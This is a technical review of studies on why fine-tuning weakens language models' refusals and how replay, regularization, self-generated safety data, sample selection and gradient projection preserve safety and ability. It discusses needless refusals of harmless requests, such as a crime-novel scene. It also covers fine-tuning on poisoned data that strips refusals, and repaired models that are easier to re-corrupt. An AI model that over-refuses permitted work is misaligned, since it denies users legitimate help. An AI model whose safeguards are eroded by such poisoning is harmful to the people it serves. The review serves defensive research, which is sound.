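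Reboundₘ = −Σₗ (q⁺ₘ − q⁻ₘ)ᵀ Kₘₗ πₗ

q⁺ₘ is the model's next-token distribution in answers that turn out safe, and q⁻ₘ is its distribution in answers that turn out unsafe. At position l of a training example, pₗ is the next-token distribution in the data and πₗ is the model's own. K describes how strongly a change at that position affects the answer under test. Drive is the pull of the new data toward safe or unsafe answers. Rebound arises because training makes the model's current output less likely to make room for the data, and a safe model's current output is mostly safe.

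The factor π⁺π⁻ helps explain why the first words matter so much. If the model is 90% likely to answer safely before it writes anything, the factor is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If that probability rises to 99% once it has written "I'm sorry, but", the factor drops to about 0.01. A change of the same size then has only about a ninth of the effect it would have had before those words.

The equation becomes simpler for answers of a single token, if a change to one token affects no other:

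ΔS ≈ η π⁺π⁻ [ Σᵢ (q⁺ᵢ − q⁻ᵢ) pᵢ − π⁺ Σᵢ (q⁺ᵢ)² + π⁻ Σᵢ (q⁻ᵢ)² ]

Suppose a hypothetical model is safe 90% of the time and has ten equally likely unsafe answers. If the new data contain none of the answers it currently gives, the first term is zero. If the model has only one way of refusing, the bracket is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If it has ten equally likely ways, the bracket is −0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.08. The model with one refusal therefore loses safety about eleven times as fast, even though the new data are the same in both cases and unrelated to safety.

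This agrees with the experiment on the four sets of refusals, and Huang and colleagues therefore advise developers to use varied safety examples. However, they trained and tested the models on the same collection of harmful prompts, so the advantage of variety might differ on new prompts.

The equation may also describe context confusion, with K large for pairs of similar questions such as those about calves and job applicants, but nobody has shown this. K is far too big to measure in a real language model, so researchers can fit the equation to many different outcomes after the fact. Huang and colleagues present their experiments as consistent with the theory, not as measurements of the two forces. The derivation also assumes that K stays fairly stable, which is plausible for short fine-tuning at low learning rates but uncertain for a long industrial run. It covers only SFT, so it can't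 show whether reinforcement learning causes less forgetting.

### Faster realignment, and what it means for repeated rounds

The theory predicts that a model that was once aligned will realign faster than it aligned at first. Earlier safety training leaves traces in q⁺ and q⁻ even after S has fallen, so the same safety data should have a stronger effect the next time.

To test this, Huang and colleagues trained models in three stages: on safe answers, then on unsafe ones, then on safe answers again. To prevent a higher safety score from giving any model an advantage in the third stage, they began it from checkpoints within half a percentage point of the original score. The models with more training in the first stage recovered faster in the third. The pattern also held for positive and negative film reviews, which suggests it has little to do with safety in particular.

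If a coding update weakens a model's refusals, a developer who controls every round of training may be able to restore them by briefly retraining on the earlier safety data, with less training than the original. This requires keeping that data. Methods such as replay try to prevent the loss in the first place.

In the same experiments, more safety training in the first stage sped up relearning but did little to prevent the rapid loss of safety in the second. Huang and colleagues stopped after the third stage, so they don't report whether the restored safety would better survive another round of fine-tuning. Their largest models had 8 billion parameters.

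The effect can also work against a developer. Models that had learned harmful advice and then unlearned it became misaligned again more quickly when trained on the harmful data a second time. A repaired model can therefore pass every behavioral test and still be easier to corrupt than one that never had the fault. People who build on someone else's open weights usually can't tell the two apart, because checking for traces as Huang and colleagues did requires the original harmful data and a checkpoint from before the model was trained on it.

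Changes in policy could cause a similar problem. If a developer once trained a model to refuse all medication questions and now wants it to answer most of them, a few old refusals left in the replay data might bring that behavior back unusually fast. The experiments did not test this case, but the theory applies equally to norms the developer wants to restore and norms it has given up.

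## Keeping refusals while learning new tasks: replay, regularization and merging

Retraining can restore lost refusals, but it would be better to keep them while the model learns its new task. Researchers have worked for years on keeping models from losing ordinary skills when they learn new ones. *Unforgotten Safety* (King Abdullah University of Science and Technology and the University of Oxford, December 2025) applies six of their methods to refusals.

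The study treats safety as the first of two tasks learned in sequence. A company trains a base model to refuse harmful requests, and a customer then uploads data for their own task. The company also trains the model on that data, so it can choose the method and reuse its safety data, but it doesn't control what the customer uploads.

### Six ways to protect an earlier task

Ordinary fine-tuning minimizes only the loss on the customer's data (L_new). This loss does not measure whether the model still refuses harmful requests, so each method needs another way to preserve refusals.

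Learning without Forgetting (LwF) keeps a frozen copy of the safe model and penalizes the new model for drifting away from it on the customer's own prompts:

L = L_new + β E[ ‖h(x) − hˢ(x)‖² ]

Here h(x) is the last internal representation of prompt x in the model being trained, hˢ(x) is its counterpart in the frozen copy, and β is the penalty's weight. This version compares the layer just before the models' outputs, whereas the original method compares the outputs themselves. LwF needs no safety examples, but if the customer's prompts are all school mathematics, the penalty never directly covers a request for a weapon.

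Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC) penalizes changes to individual weights according to how much each one matters for safety:

L = L_new + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θˢᵢ)²

θˢᵢ is the value of weight i after safety training. Fᵢ comes from a quantity called the Fisher information and measures how sensitive the safety loss is to that weight. If Fᵢ is a hundred times larger for one weight than for another, moving it the same distance costs a hundred times as much. The developer needs safety data to estimate these values, but not during the later training.

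Average Gradient Episodic Memory (A-GEM) stores some safety examples and uses them to check every update. A gradient is the direction in which changing the weights raises a loss fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. A-GEM computes one gradient, g, on the customer's examples and another, s, on the stored safety examples. If their product g·s is negative, the planned step would raise the safety loss, so the method replaces g with

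g − (g·s / ‖s‖²) s

Suppose a model has two weights, with g = (2, −1) and s = (0, 1). The dot product is −1, and the corrected gradient is (2, 0). Training still changes the first weight but leaves the second unchanged. This protection is exact only for very small steps. It also covers only the average of the sampled safety examples, so refusal of a particular request can still weaken.

Dark Experience Replay (DER) stores harmful prompts together with the safe model's logits, the scores it gives every possible next token before they become probabilities. Later training has to reproduce those scores:

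L = L_new + λ E[ ‖f(x) − z‖² ]

where x is a stored prompt, z the stored logits and f(x) the current model's logits. The text of a refusal records one word at each position. The logits also record the alternatives, for instance that "I'm sorry" and "I can't" were both likely openings and "Sure" was not. This takes up more space. With Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a refusal of 100 tokens comes with 3.2 million scores.

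Refresh Learning replays stored prompts and refusals too, but it precedes each update with a step of deliberate unlearning:

θ ← θ + γ F⁻¹ ∇L_new + noise

The plus sign means this step increases the loss. Because of the factor F⁻¹, the step mostly changes weights that matter little for safety. The model then relearns. This process is meant to keep the model from memorizing old examples so exactly that it generalizes badly.

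MagMax merges models after training, without changing the training itself. It subtracts the base model's weights from those of the safe model and from those of the final model. For each weight, it keeps the larger of the two changes, scales it and adds it to the base model. Suppose safety training raised a weight by 0.03 and training on the customer's data then lowered it to 0.01 above its original value. MagMax would keep the 0.03 change. But if the customer's data had raised the weight to 0.05 above its original value, MagMax would keep that change, even if the refusals depended on the earlier value.

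### Results on harmless data

The researchers safety-trained the base version of Llama 2 7B themselves, using 10,000 examples from WildJailbreak. Half were harmful requests with detailed refusals, and half were harmless requests that sound dangerous. They then fine-tuned the safe model with LoRA on 5,000 school mathematics problems (GSM8K), 5,000 film reviews labeled positive or negative (SST2), or 10,000 Python exercises. The attack success rates below are averages over three collections of harmful requests, as judged by another model, Llama Guard 3. All figures are percentages.

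| Training method | Mathematics: attacks | Mathematics: correct | Reviews: attacks | Reviews: correct | Code: attacks | Code: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 24.8 | 6.2 | 95.4 | 46.4 | 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 23.8 | 1.6 | 92.2 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| LwF | 2.7 | 20.4 | 2.1 | 94.5 | 4.3 | 18.9 |
| MagMax | 16.0 | 22.8 | 2.2 | 90.4 | 9.3 | 14.6 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 22.6 | 1.6 | 95.4 | 0.4 | 20.7 |
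| DER | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.7 | 94.4 | 0.5 | 18.9 |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2 | 22.0 | 0.2 | 87.3 | 0.0 | 20.1 |

Every method reduced the attack success rate on every task. A-GEM, DER and Refresh Learning, which all use stored safety data during later training, kept it below 2%. EWC did worst. Its penalty was evidently too weak for the mathematics data and too strong for the code, where the model solved fewer than half as many problems as after ordinary fine-tuning.

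Some of the differences in task accuracy could be due to chance. DER's deficit is only three of 164 problems on the code test and 14 of 500 in mathematics. Refresh Learning's loss of 8.1 points on film reviews is too large to be due to chance.

On harmless data, A-GEM looks at least as good as DER, since it matched ordinary fine-tuning on reviews and code and its safety was almost the same as DER's. DER did better only when the customer's data included harmful examples.

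### Poisoned data, and the case for DER

In the harder test, a tenth of the customer's data was harmful, pairing dangerous requests with answers that comply. The researchers tested the three methods that had best balanced safety and accuracy, along with three existing defenses. SafeInstr mixes safety examples into the new data as ordinary text. Lisa alternates between safety data and the customer's data while limiting how far the weights drift. SafeLoRA projects the update onto a subspace associated with safety.

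| Training method | Attacks after mathematics | Attacks after reviews | Attacks after code | Harmless prompts refused after mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.7% | 78.3% | 86.9% | 1.3% |
| SafeInstr | 5.8% | 6.4% | 7.2% | Not reported |
| Lisa | 1.8% | 6.6% | 1.2% | 18.0% |
| SafeLoRA | 24.4% | 72.4% | 35.5% | Not reported |
| A-GEM | 16.6% | 15.0% | 6.8% | Not reported |
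| LwF | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 3.0% |
| DER | 2.3% | 5.9% | 1.7% | 14.4% |

Lisa had lower attack success rates than DER after mathematics and code, and LwF had a lower one after film reviews, so the paper's conclusion that DER outperforms the other methods is too strong. DER's strength is consistency. When harmful examples made up 30% of the mathematics data, DER's rate was 4.8%, compared with 7.1% for Lisa and 59.9% for LwF. With Mistral 7B, DER's rate was 7.1% and Lisa's was 19.5%. Lisa had the lower rate on Gemma 2 2B, at 0.6% against DER's 4.0%, but the model solved only 21.0% of the mathematics problems with Lisa, compared with 32.6% with DER.

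LwF's figures may include a copying error. Its three attack success rates are identical for harmless and poisoned data, which is an unlikely coincidence, and another table lists 2.8% instead of 2.7% for harmless mathematics. If one set was copied by mistake, that would also help explain the sudden jump to 55.6% with 20% harmful data.

DER probably did well because it compares the new model with the old one on harmful prompts, where the behavior has to stay the same. LwF compares them on the customer's prompts, and EWC compares their weights, not their answers. A-GEM uses harmful prompts, but only to remove conflicts between gradients, and the poisoned examples conflict with the safety examples almost by design. SafeInstr replays refusals as text, so comparing it with DER gives some idea of how much DER's logits add. The logits seem to have helped after training on mathematics and code but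 made little difference after training on film reviews.

DER also caused more needless refusals, about eleven times as many after mathematics as ordinary fine-tuning did. This is unsurprising, because the stored examples were all refusals. Adding harmless requests that sound dangerous might reduce the problem, but the researchers did not test this. The original safety training had included 5,000 such requests. The researchers did find that DER needs very little data. Cutting the stored examples from 250 to 50 raised its attack success rate after poisoned mathematics only from 2.3% to 3.5%.

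The three models tested are old and small. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and none has more than about 7 billion parameters. Their safety training was a single round of SFT on 10,000 examples, much less than a released chat model gets. The adaptation was also short, at about 3,000 updates for mathematics, and no further training followed. The experiment therefore shows that replay can protect refusals through one small task, but it did not test DER over ten rounds or over a stage as large as Olmo 3's SFT, which has 2.15 million examples.

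### When the old safety data are not available

Replay requires the original safety data, which companies rarely publish even when they publish the weights. *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) avoids this requirement by having the model write its own safety examples.

They begin with a list of 38 topics, such as theft, self-harm and privacy violations. For each topic, they write a prompt that tells the model it has just refused a specific request of this kind and asks it to repeat the request. They also write the start of the model's reply, up to the point where the request should appear, and let the model complete it. Generating 512 completions per topic gives 19,456 candidate requests.

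They then use a small language model to measure how predictable each request is, and discard the most and least predictable 5%. They also remove near-duplicates and off-topic requests. The main model answers the remaining requests, and a separate classifier, WildGuard, checks the answers. If an answer is unsafe, they show the model the request again, tell it that the request is harmful and ask it to refuse, then replace the unsafe answer with the refusal. The process takes about 13 minutes on one H100 chip, and the examples can be reused for many later tasks.

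During fine-tuning, one example in ten comes from this collection, and half of those are revised refusals where possible. Fang and colleagues tested the method on four models and five tasks, covering mathematics, common sense and medical questions. The table gives the share of harmful answers on four safety tests, averaged over the five tasks.

| Training data | OLMo 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
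|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 0.60% | 3.73% | 12.39% | 37.25% |
| New task only | 0.95% | 6.28% | 16.41% | 45.54% |
| With Aegis, a public safety dataset | 2.53% | 3.62% | 11.78% | 12.81% |
| With BeaverTails, a public safety dataset | 14.01% | 31.60% | 42.21% | 43.42% |
| With the original safety data | 0.60% | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| With the model's own examples | 0.50% | 0.58% | 10.70% | 13.68% |

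Substituting a public dataset can make a model less safe. Fang and colleagues added only examples that BeaverTails labels as safe, yet three of the four models became much more harmful than they were without those examples. They attribute this to noisy labels. Aegis helped three models and harmed OLMo 2.

OLMo 2 gives the fairest test of whether a model's own examples can replace its original safety data, because Ai2 published that data and the researchers could replay it. The model's own examples worked as well as the originals. For the other models, the method also improved safety. Mistral, for example, gave far fewer harmful answers after fine-tuning than before, so it must have learned new refusals.

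For Llama 3, replaying its own past behavior did little, and these new refusals came mostly from new safety training on cases it had been getting wrong. In an experiment on the processing steps, 6.28% of answers were harmful without any of Llama 3's examples in the mixture, and 5.91% were harmful when the examples were added unprocessed. Filtering the requests and excluding unsafe answers lowered the share to 4.99%, while filtering the requests and revising the unsafe answers lowered it to 0.58%.

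Fang and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument that generated data can stand in for the original. Let C be the original safety data, made up of requests from a distribution D and answers from a distribution μ. Let Ĉ be the generated data, with requests from D̂ and answers from the model's own distribution π. The divergence between the two datasets splits into two parts:

KL(C‖Ĉ) = KL(D‖D̂) + E[ KL(μ(·|x) ‖ π(·|x)) ]

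One part measures how much the generated requests differ from the real ones, and the other measures how much the model's answers differ from those it learned from. The researchers consider both small, but the generated requests scored only 0.455 for similarity to OLMo 2's originals, on a scale where 1 means that two collections of text are indistinguishable. The average for three public datasets was lower, at 0.293. Llama 3's answers also had to be revised, which suggests that they differ from what a developer would want to replay.

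More generated data did not always help. When its share rose from 10% to 30%, Llama 3's rate of harmful answers to disguised requests after training on school mathematics rose from 0.86% to 8.07%. The researchers suggest that so much extra data introduces noise, but they did not test this explanation. Task accuracy usually fell by less than one point. Mistral was an exception, falling from 82.4% to 73.1% on a pronoun test, but its results varied so much between runs that one run may have failed.

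The tests may overstate the results for two reasons. Fang and colleagues used WildGuard both to choose which answers to revise and to grade the final models, so training could have fitted the models to WildGuard's particular judgments. They also did not measure needless refusals. They count it as a safety failure that Llama 3 agreed to write a vivid description of a murder scene for a crime novel. Many novelists would think the model was right, and training it to refuse would make it less useful without making anyone safer.

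### Dropping the examples that do the damage

Fine-tuning can also become safer without any safety data, if the developer leaves out the examples that weaken refusals most. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* looks for them by the size of their gradient,

Gᵢ = ‖∇L(xᵢ, yᵢ)‖

which measures how strongly one example would change the weights. The researchers sorted the Dolly dataset by this number and fine-tuned models on 3,000 examples at a time. Llama 3.1 8B started with an attack success rate of 3.2%. This rose to 15.1% after training on the examples with the largest gradients, 9.8% with a random selection, and 4.9% with examples near the median.

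The damaging examples had very short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens compared with 54.6 for examples near the median, and were not about dangerous subjects. Many asked the model to classify something or pick out a fact. A chat model normally replies in full sentences, so training it to give one-word answers requires a large correction. This fits the idea that fine-tuning harms refusals by changing how answers begin. The researchers connect the result with elasticity, because training on these examples moved the models closer to their base versions.

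Their method repeats the selection for every batch. It discards examples whose loss is more than one standard deviation from the average, computes gradients for the rest, and trains on the 20% of the batch whose gradients are closest to the median. They tested it on four tasks learned in sequence: Dolly, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. These are the attack success rates, averaged over the four stages and three runs.

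| Training method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| A random fifth of the data | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Penalty on KL divergence from the original model | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| EWC | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| O-LoRA (separate directions for each task) | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Examples near the median gradient | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

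The row for random data controls for dataset size, because a model trained on a fifth of the examples has less opportunity to change. Using less data accounts for about a fifth of the improvement in Qwen2.5 and nearly half in the other two models, and the selection of examples accounts for the rest. Capping the size of each update alone gave 31.2% on Qwen2.5, so the content of the examples matters as well as the size of the updates.

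Training near the median is a compromise between safety and task performance. Training on the examples with the smallest gradients was even safer in all three models, at 8.4%, 13.3% and 3.0%, but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points. Training near the median was at most a tenth of a point worse than ordinary fine-tuning on the tasks, and sometimes better. It also reduced the forgetting of earlier tasks in Qwen3, which still solved 61.8% of the mathematics problems at the end of the sequence, compared with 40.4% after ordinary fine-tuning.

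Task order mattered a great deal. In two other orders, Llama 3.1's attack success rate with the selected examples was 1.0% and 0.8%, and the rates for random selection were also much lower than in the table. These percentages therefore may not carry over to another sequence. The rates also varied widely across the four stages being averaged, so a developer about to release a model needs the figure for the last stage.

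### Better settings and averaged weights

Some of the loss may come from poorly chosen training settings rather than the new task. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on Dolly with an earlier study's settings and measured an attack success rate of 15.96%. They varied the size of each training step and the number of examples used to compute it. The best combination reduced the rate to 4.62% and raised the instruction-following score from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10. On Alpaca, the attack success rate fell from 18.46% to 8.08%, but the instruction-following score also fell slightly.

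They favor an explanation based on a "safety basin", a region around the original weights where the model stays safe. Safety collapses abruptly at the edge of this region, and large, noisy training steps can carry the model over it. When they added enough random noise to the weights to wipe out the refusals, it had only a mild effect on usefulness.

This is relevant to *Unforgotten Safety*, which shares four researchers with the study. *Unforgotten Safety* used one learning rate and batches of only five examples for all its training, and its comparison didn't include a carefully tuned version of ordinary fine-tuning. Better settings might have narrowed the gap between DER and the 66.0% baseline.

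Kim and colleagues also propose keeping a running average of the weights, known as an exponential moving average (EMA):

θ_avg,t = η θ_avg,t−1 + (1 − η) θ_t

where θ_t is the model after t steps and the average starts from the original model. With η = 0.25, the attack success rate after Dolly fell to 2.70%, without any safety data. Replaying safety examples gave 4.81% in the same experiment, A-GEM 0.58%, and a simple penalty on changing the weights 14.42%. As in *Unforgotten Safety*, the methods that used safety data did far better than a penalty on weights alone. The averaged model scored 4.33 for following instructions, above A-GEM's 3.81.

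The formula does not fully explain this result. If the average is kept separate from the model being trained, as the paper describes, the original weights' share of it is multiplied by η at every step. With η = 0.25, that share falls below 0.1% after five steps, and the average is almost identical to the newest weights. Averages meant to preserve old weights normally use a value close to 1. The paper also gives η as 0.1 in one place and 0.25 in another. The measured improvement may well be real, but anyone trying to reproduce it would do better to work from the code than from the equation.

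The 2.70% figure is for direct requests, scored by a test that counts an answer as safe if it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "illegal". On disguised requests from WildJailbreak, judged by a language model, the averaged Llama 2 still gave harmful answers 37.25% of the time, down from 57.50% after ordinary fine-tuning. The rate for Qwen2.5 3B was 70.55%. Kim and colleagues write that fine-tuning's safety problems "can largely be avoided", but their evidence supports this only for direct requests.

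### What each method requires

The methods differ in what a developer must have kept from earlier rounds, which often decides the choice before accuracy does.

| Method | Old safety data | Other material from the old model | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| LwF | None | A frozen copy to run during training | Running a second model on every example |
| EWC | Once, to estimate importance | Old weights and their importance values | Estimating importance, then a small penalty |
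| A-GEM | A few hundred examples | None | A second gradient |
| DER | A few hundred prompts | Stored logits | Training on the stored prompts |
| Refresh Learning | A few hundred examples | Importance values | An unlearning step before every update |
| MagMax | None | Base weights and safe weights | Merging after training |
| GR-SAP | None | The old model, to write examples | About 13 minutes on an H100 per model, then a tenth of the training data |
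| Gradient-based selection | None | None beyond the starting weights | About 1.5 times the training time |
| Weight averaging | None | None beyond the starting weights | Keeping one more copy of the weights |

Someone who has downloaded an open model can use more of these methods than the table suggests. Anyone with the weights can compute the logits DER needs for any prompt, without the original developer's help, and Fang and colleagues' generated requests could supply the prompts. None of the four studies tried this combination. Matching the old model's logits would also preserve its mistakes, whereas most of the benefit for Llama 3 came from correcting them.

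Replay also requires a developer to update the stored examples whenever its policy changes. Gradient-based selection and weight averaging require no such updates, but they do not let the developer directly specify which behavior to keep.

All of these methods work only if whoever runs the training chooses to use them. *Unforgotten Safety* could defend against poisoned data because the company still controlled the second round of training, even though the customer had chosen the examples. When people train downloaded weights themselves, the methods can only help them avoid weakening the model's refusals by accident.

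## Adding safety without losing ability: orthogonal gradient projection

While fine-tuning a safe model for mathematics may make it less safe, training a finished model to refuse harmful requests may cause it to lose factual knowledge, reasoning or the ability to follow instructions. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, a 2026 preprint by Guanglong Sun, Siyuan Zhang and colleagues at Tsinghua University, treats this loss of ability, known as the alignment tax, as catastrophic forgetting. To counter the forgetting, it proposes a training rule called Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Safety Alignment (OGPSA).

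### Is the alignment tax a kind of forgetting?

Sun and colleagues argue that the loss of general ability comes mainly from forgetting between training stages. Each stage brings new data and often a new kind of loss function, and its updates change weights that the model's general abilities depend on. In their experiments, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 64.3% to 57.3% after safety SFT and to 51.9% after a further stage of DPO. Its score on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, fell from 3.3% to 0.8% and then to 0.5%.

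The losses accumulated less consistently in Llama 3.1 8B. DPO alone lowered its IFEval score from 67.3% to 41.2%, while SFT followed by DPO lowered it slightly less, to 43.3%.

Researchers also disagree about what happens to the lost ability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes catastrophic forgetting, which destroys knowledge, from the alignment tax, which leaves the knowledge in the model but makes it harder to use. Some of Sun and colleagues' results fit the alignment tax better. Qwen lost most of its SimpleQA score, but its score on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell only from 73.5% to 72.1%.

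One possible reason is that every answer the model had to imitate or prefer was a refusal written by GPT-4o-mini, so it may have started to decline ordinary questions too. The study used only the harmful half of XSTest, so it did not measure needless refusals.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes the alignment tax as a set of trade-offs that depend on how researchers train and test a model, and warns against assuming that a loss of ability is unavoidable. This seems the safer reading, because Sun and colleagues' evidence that safety training interferes with ability is indirect. When they removed the part of each safety update that should interfere, the model kept more of its ability.

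### How the projection works

OGPSA needs a few small reference datasets, each representing one general ability. Training then proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on each reference dataset, giving g₁, g₂ and so on.
2. Turn these gradients into perpendicular directions of length 1. The first is u₁ = g₁/‖g₁‖. For the second, subtract the part of g₂ that points along u₁, then divide the remainder by its length. Drop any gradient that has almost nothing left. The resulting directions are the columns of a matrix U.
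3. At each training step, compute the safety gradient g and replace it with g − UUᵀg. This removes everything in g that points along the protected directions.
4. Update the weights with what remains.
5. After K steps, compute U again, because the reference gradients change as the model does.

In the main experiments, Sun and colleagues used 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones. These two sets gave U only two columns, although the models have 7 or 8 billion weights, so the projection added little computation to training. They recomputed U every 30 steps in SFT and every 5 in DPO.

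A model with two weights is enough to show the effect. Suppose that the gradient of the general loss is (1, 0) and the safety gradient is (−3, 4). Training moves against the gradient, so an ordinary step of size η changes the weights by η(3, −4). To first order, the two losses change by

general loss: (1, 0) · η(3, −4) = 3η

safety loss: (−3, 4) · η(3, −4) = −25η

The step makes the model safer but less able. Here U has the single column (1, 0), and the projection turns the safety gradient into (0, 4). The weights now change by η(0, −4), which gives

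general loss: (1, 0) · η(0, −4) = 0

safety loss: (−3, 4) · η(0, −4) = −16η

The model keeps its general ability and still becomes safer, but its safety improves by 9η, or 36%, less than with an ordinary step. Sun and colleagues prove that no other direction perpendicular to the reference gradients lowers the safety loss faster.

### Where the guarantee stops

As with A-GEM, the protection is exact only for very small steps. Suppose the general loss in the example is x + y²/2, where x and y are the two weights, and training starts at x = y = 0, where the gradient is (1, 0) as before. A hundred projected steps with η = 0.01 and the same safety gradient move y to −4, which raises the general loss by 8 although every step was perpendicular to the original gradient. Once y moved away from 0, the general gradient gained a y component, which the outdated U did not include.

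Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, analyze this problem for the reverse case, where ordinary fine-tuning damages safety. They prove that training can begin perpendicular to the sensitive directions and still curve into them. Under their assumptions, the movement in those directions grows at least with the square of training time and the damage with its fourth power, so doubling a short run could multiply the damage by sixteen. They did not measure the curvature responsible, because computing it for a large model is too expensive. However, their argument implies that a projection has to be updated as training goes on, and Sun and colleagues' own test supports this. They trained Qwen with DPO and varied how often they recomputed U:

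| U recomputed | SimpleQA | IFEval | Resistance to jailbreaks (StrongReject) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No projection | 1.57% | 63.22% | 63.60% |
| Never after the start | 1.50% | 60.81% | 65.07% |
| Every 10 steps | 2.91% | 61.92% | 65.04% |
| Every 5 steps | 3.35% | 63.40% | 72.64% |
| Every 2 steps | 3.49% | 59.89% | 80.59% |

Keeping U fixed did not protect performance on SimpleQA. Updating U more often helped on SimpleQA and against jailbreaks, but instruction following was best when U was updated every five steps, so a developer has to tune the interval.

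The guarantee also covers only the abilities that the reference data represent. After DPO, Qwen scored 1.94% on SimpleQA when the reference data were only helpful answers, compared with 3.17% when they were truthful answers. Surprisingly, using 200 school mathematics problems as reference data in the SFT stage raised the SimpleQA score from 0.79% to 3.44%, although the problems don't teach the facts that SimpleQA tests. This is hard to explain if the low score came from overwritten knowledge. A simpler explanation is that all the reference sets reward answering a question, so protecting any of them makes the model less likely to refuse everything, but the study did not test this.

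Another drawback is that the projection removes helpful components along with harmful ones. If the safety gradient in the example were (3, 4), an ordinary step would lower the general loss by 3η and make the model safer. OGPSA would cut the gradient to (0, 4) and lose the reduction in general loss, whereas A-GEM would leave the gradient unchanged because it does not conflict with the general one.

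Such overlap seems to be common. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) studied five Llama and Qwen models with up to 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned models on mathematics mixed with 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the weight change that lay along the main directions of earlier alignment training. The models became less harmful but also worse at mathematics. Removing random directions reduced harm about as fast and reduced mathematical ability less. They used fixed directions, unlike OGPSA, but their result is a reason to doubt that safety and ability occupy separate parts of a model.

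### What the average gain measures

For SFT followed by DPO, Sun and colleagues report that OGPSA raised the average gain from 33.98% to 42.74% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 19.74% to 32.98% on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their detailed scores reproduce these figures if the gain is the mean relative change over ten tests:

average gain = (1/10) Σ (new score − original score) / original score

This measure mixes four safety tests with six ability tests, and it gives disproportionate weight to any test with a low starting score. Qwen originally refused 16.0% of toxic requests from WildChat. Ordinary safety training raised this to 65.8%, a 311% increase that contributes 31 of the 34 points in the average gain.

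The improvement from OGPSA depends just as heavily on SimpleQA, where Qwen scored 0.53% without the projection and 3.03% with it. That 2.5-percentage-point difference accounts for 7.5 points of the 8.8-point rise in the average gain. If SimpleQA is excluded, Qwen's gain rises only from 47.1% to 48.5%, and Llama's falls from 31.4% to 28.6%.

Plain averages of the safety and ability scores give a clearer picture:

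| Training | Qwen: safety | Qwen: ability | Llama: safety | Llama: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.8 | 56.9 | 62.7 | 49.3 |
| SFT | 85.4 | 53.7 | 79.8 | 47.0 |
| SFT with OGPSA | 83.1 | 55.7 | 80.1 | 48.7 |
| DPO | 72.6 | 55.3 | 72.9 | 40.4 |
| DPO with OGPSA | 78.9 | 56.5 | 73.8 | 49.2 |
| SFT then DPO | 88.4 | 51.8 | 79.7 | 43.1 |
| SFT then DPO, with OGPSA | 87.8 | 55.0 | 80.0 | 47.9 |
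| SFT then DPO, with general examples mixed in | 73.7 | 54.1 | 69.2 | 48.0 |

OGPSA helped preserve ability in all six comparisons. After both stages, it prevented about three fifths of Qwen's loss of ability and three quarters of Llama's, with almost no change in average safety. Mixing 10,000 general examples into the training data, a form of replay, protected ability about as well but made the models much less safe. OGPSA appears to help, though much less than the average gain suggests.

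The safety averages don't show how results differed by type of request. Llama's refusals of toxic WildChat requests fell from 59.4% to 45.8% with OGPSA, while its refusals of requests involving stereotypes rose from 72.6% to 88.1%. For a developer who cares most about toxic requests, the gain would not make up for the loss. The safety score was higher after DPO with OGPSA, which is welcome but unexplained because the theory predicts slower progress on safety. The results also include no measure of variation between runs.

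### The same idea in reinforcement learning, and other ways to reduce the tax

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, apply a similar projection to reinforcement learning. They protect the model's internal representations of general text instead of its gradients. Let the columns of K be the inputs that a layer with weights W receives from 1,000 examples of common sense, mathematics and code. If a safety update Δ satisfies ΔK = 0, then

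(W + Δ)K = WK

and the layer gives the same outputs for those inputs, however large the update is. In practice few directions satisfy this exactly, so the method also allows directions that those inputs barely use.

On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the attack success rate on HarmBench fell from 13.8% to 0.5%, while accuracy in school mathematics stayed at about 82%. On Llama 3 8B, the attack success rate fell from 7.5% to 0.2% with no loss in mathematics accuracy, but the instruction-following score dropped by about three points. Niu and colleagues also compared the projection with a penalty on KL divergence from the original model. The penalty preserved general ability but lost much of the safety gain, because it also kept the model close to its old behavior on harmful requests.

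Overlap was a problem in their experiments too. When they enlarged the protected set from 500 to 2,000 examples, the models kept more ability but became less safe.

The amount of ability lost to safety training varies by model. In Niu and colleagues' tests, ordinary DPO on safety labels reduced Llama 3 8B's accuracy in school mathematics from 75.4% to 62.6%, but Qwen's only from 81.7% to 80.7%. Sun and colleagues drew on the same public safety dataset and also found that DPO reduced Llama's ability far more than Qwen's.

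The choice of training examples also affects how much general ability a model loses. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) select preference pairs without changing the update rule. Their method, BALIGN, avoids three kinds of pair: those where the original model already strongly favors one answer, those whose answers differ greatly in length, and those whose wording resembles general training text. When they sorted pairs by the first criterion, training on the lowest-risk group lowered general ability by 0.08 points, and training on the fourth group lowered it by 0.84. Both groups improved the model's agreement with human preferences by the same 3.33 points.

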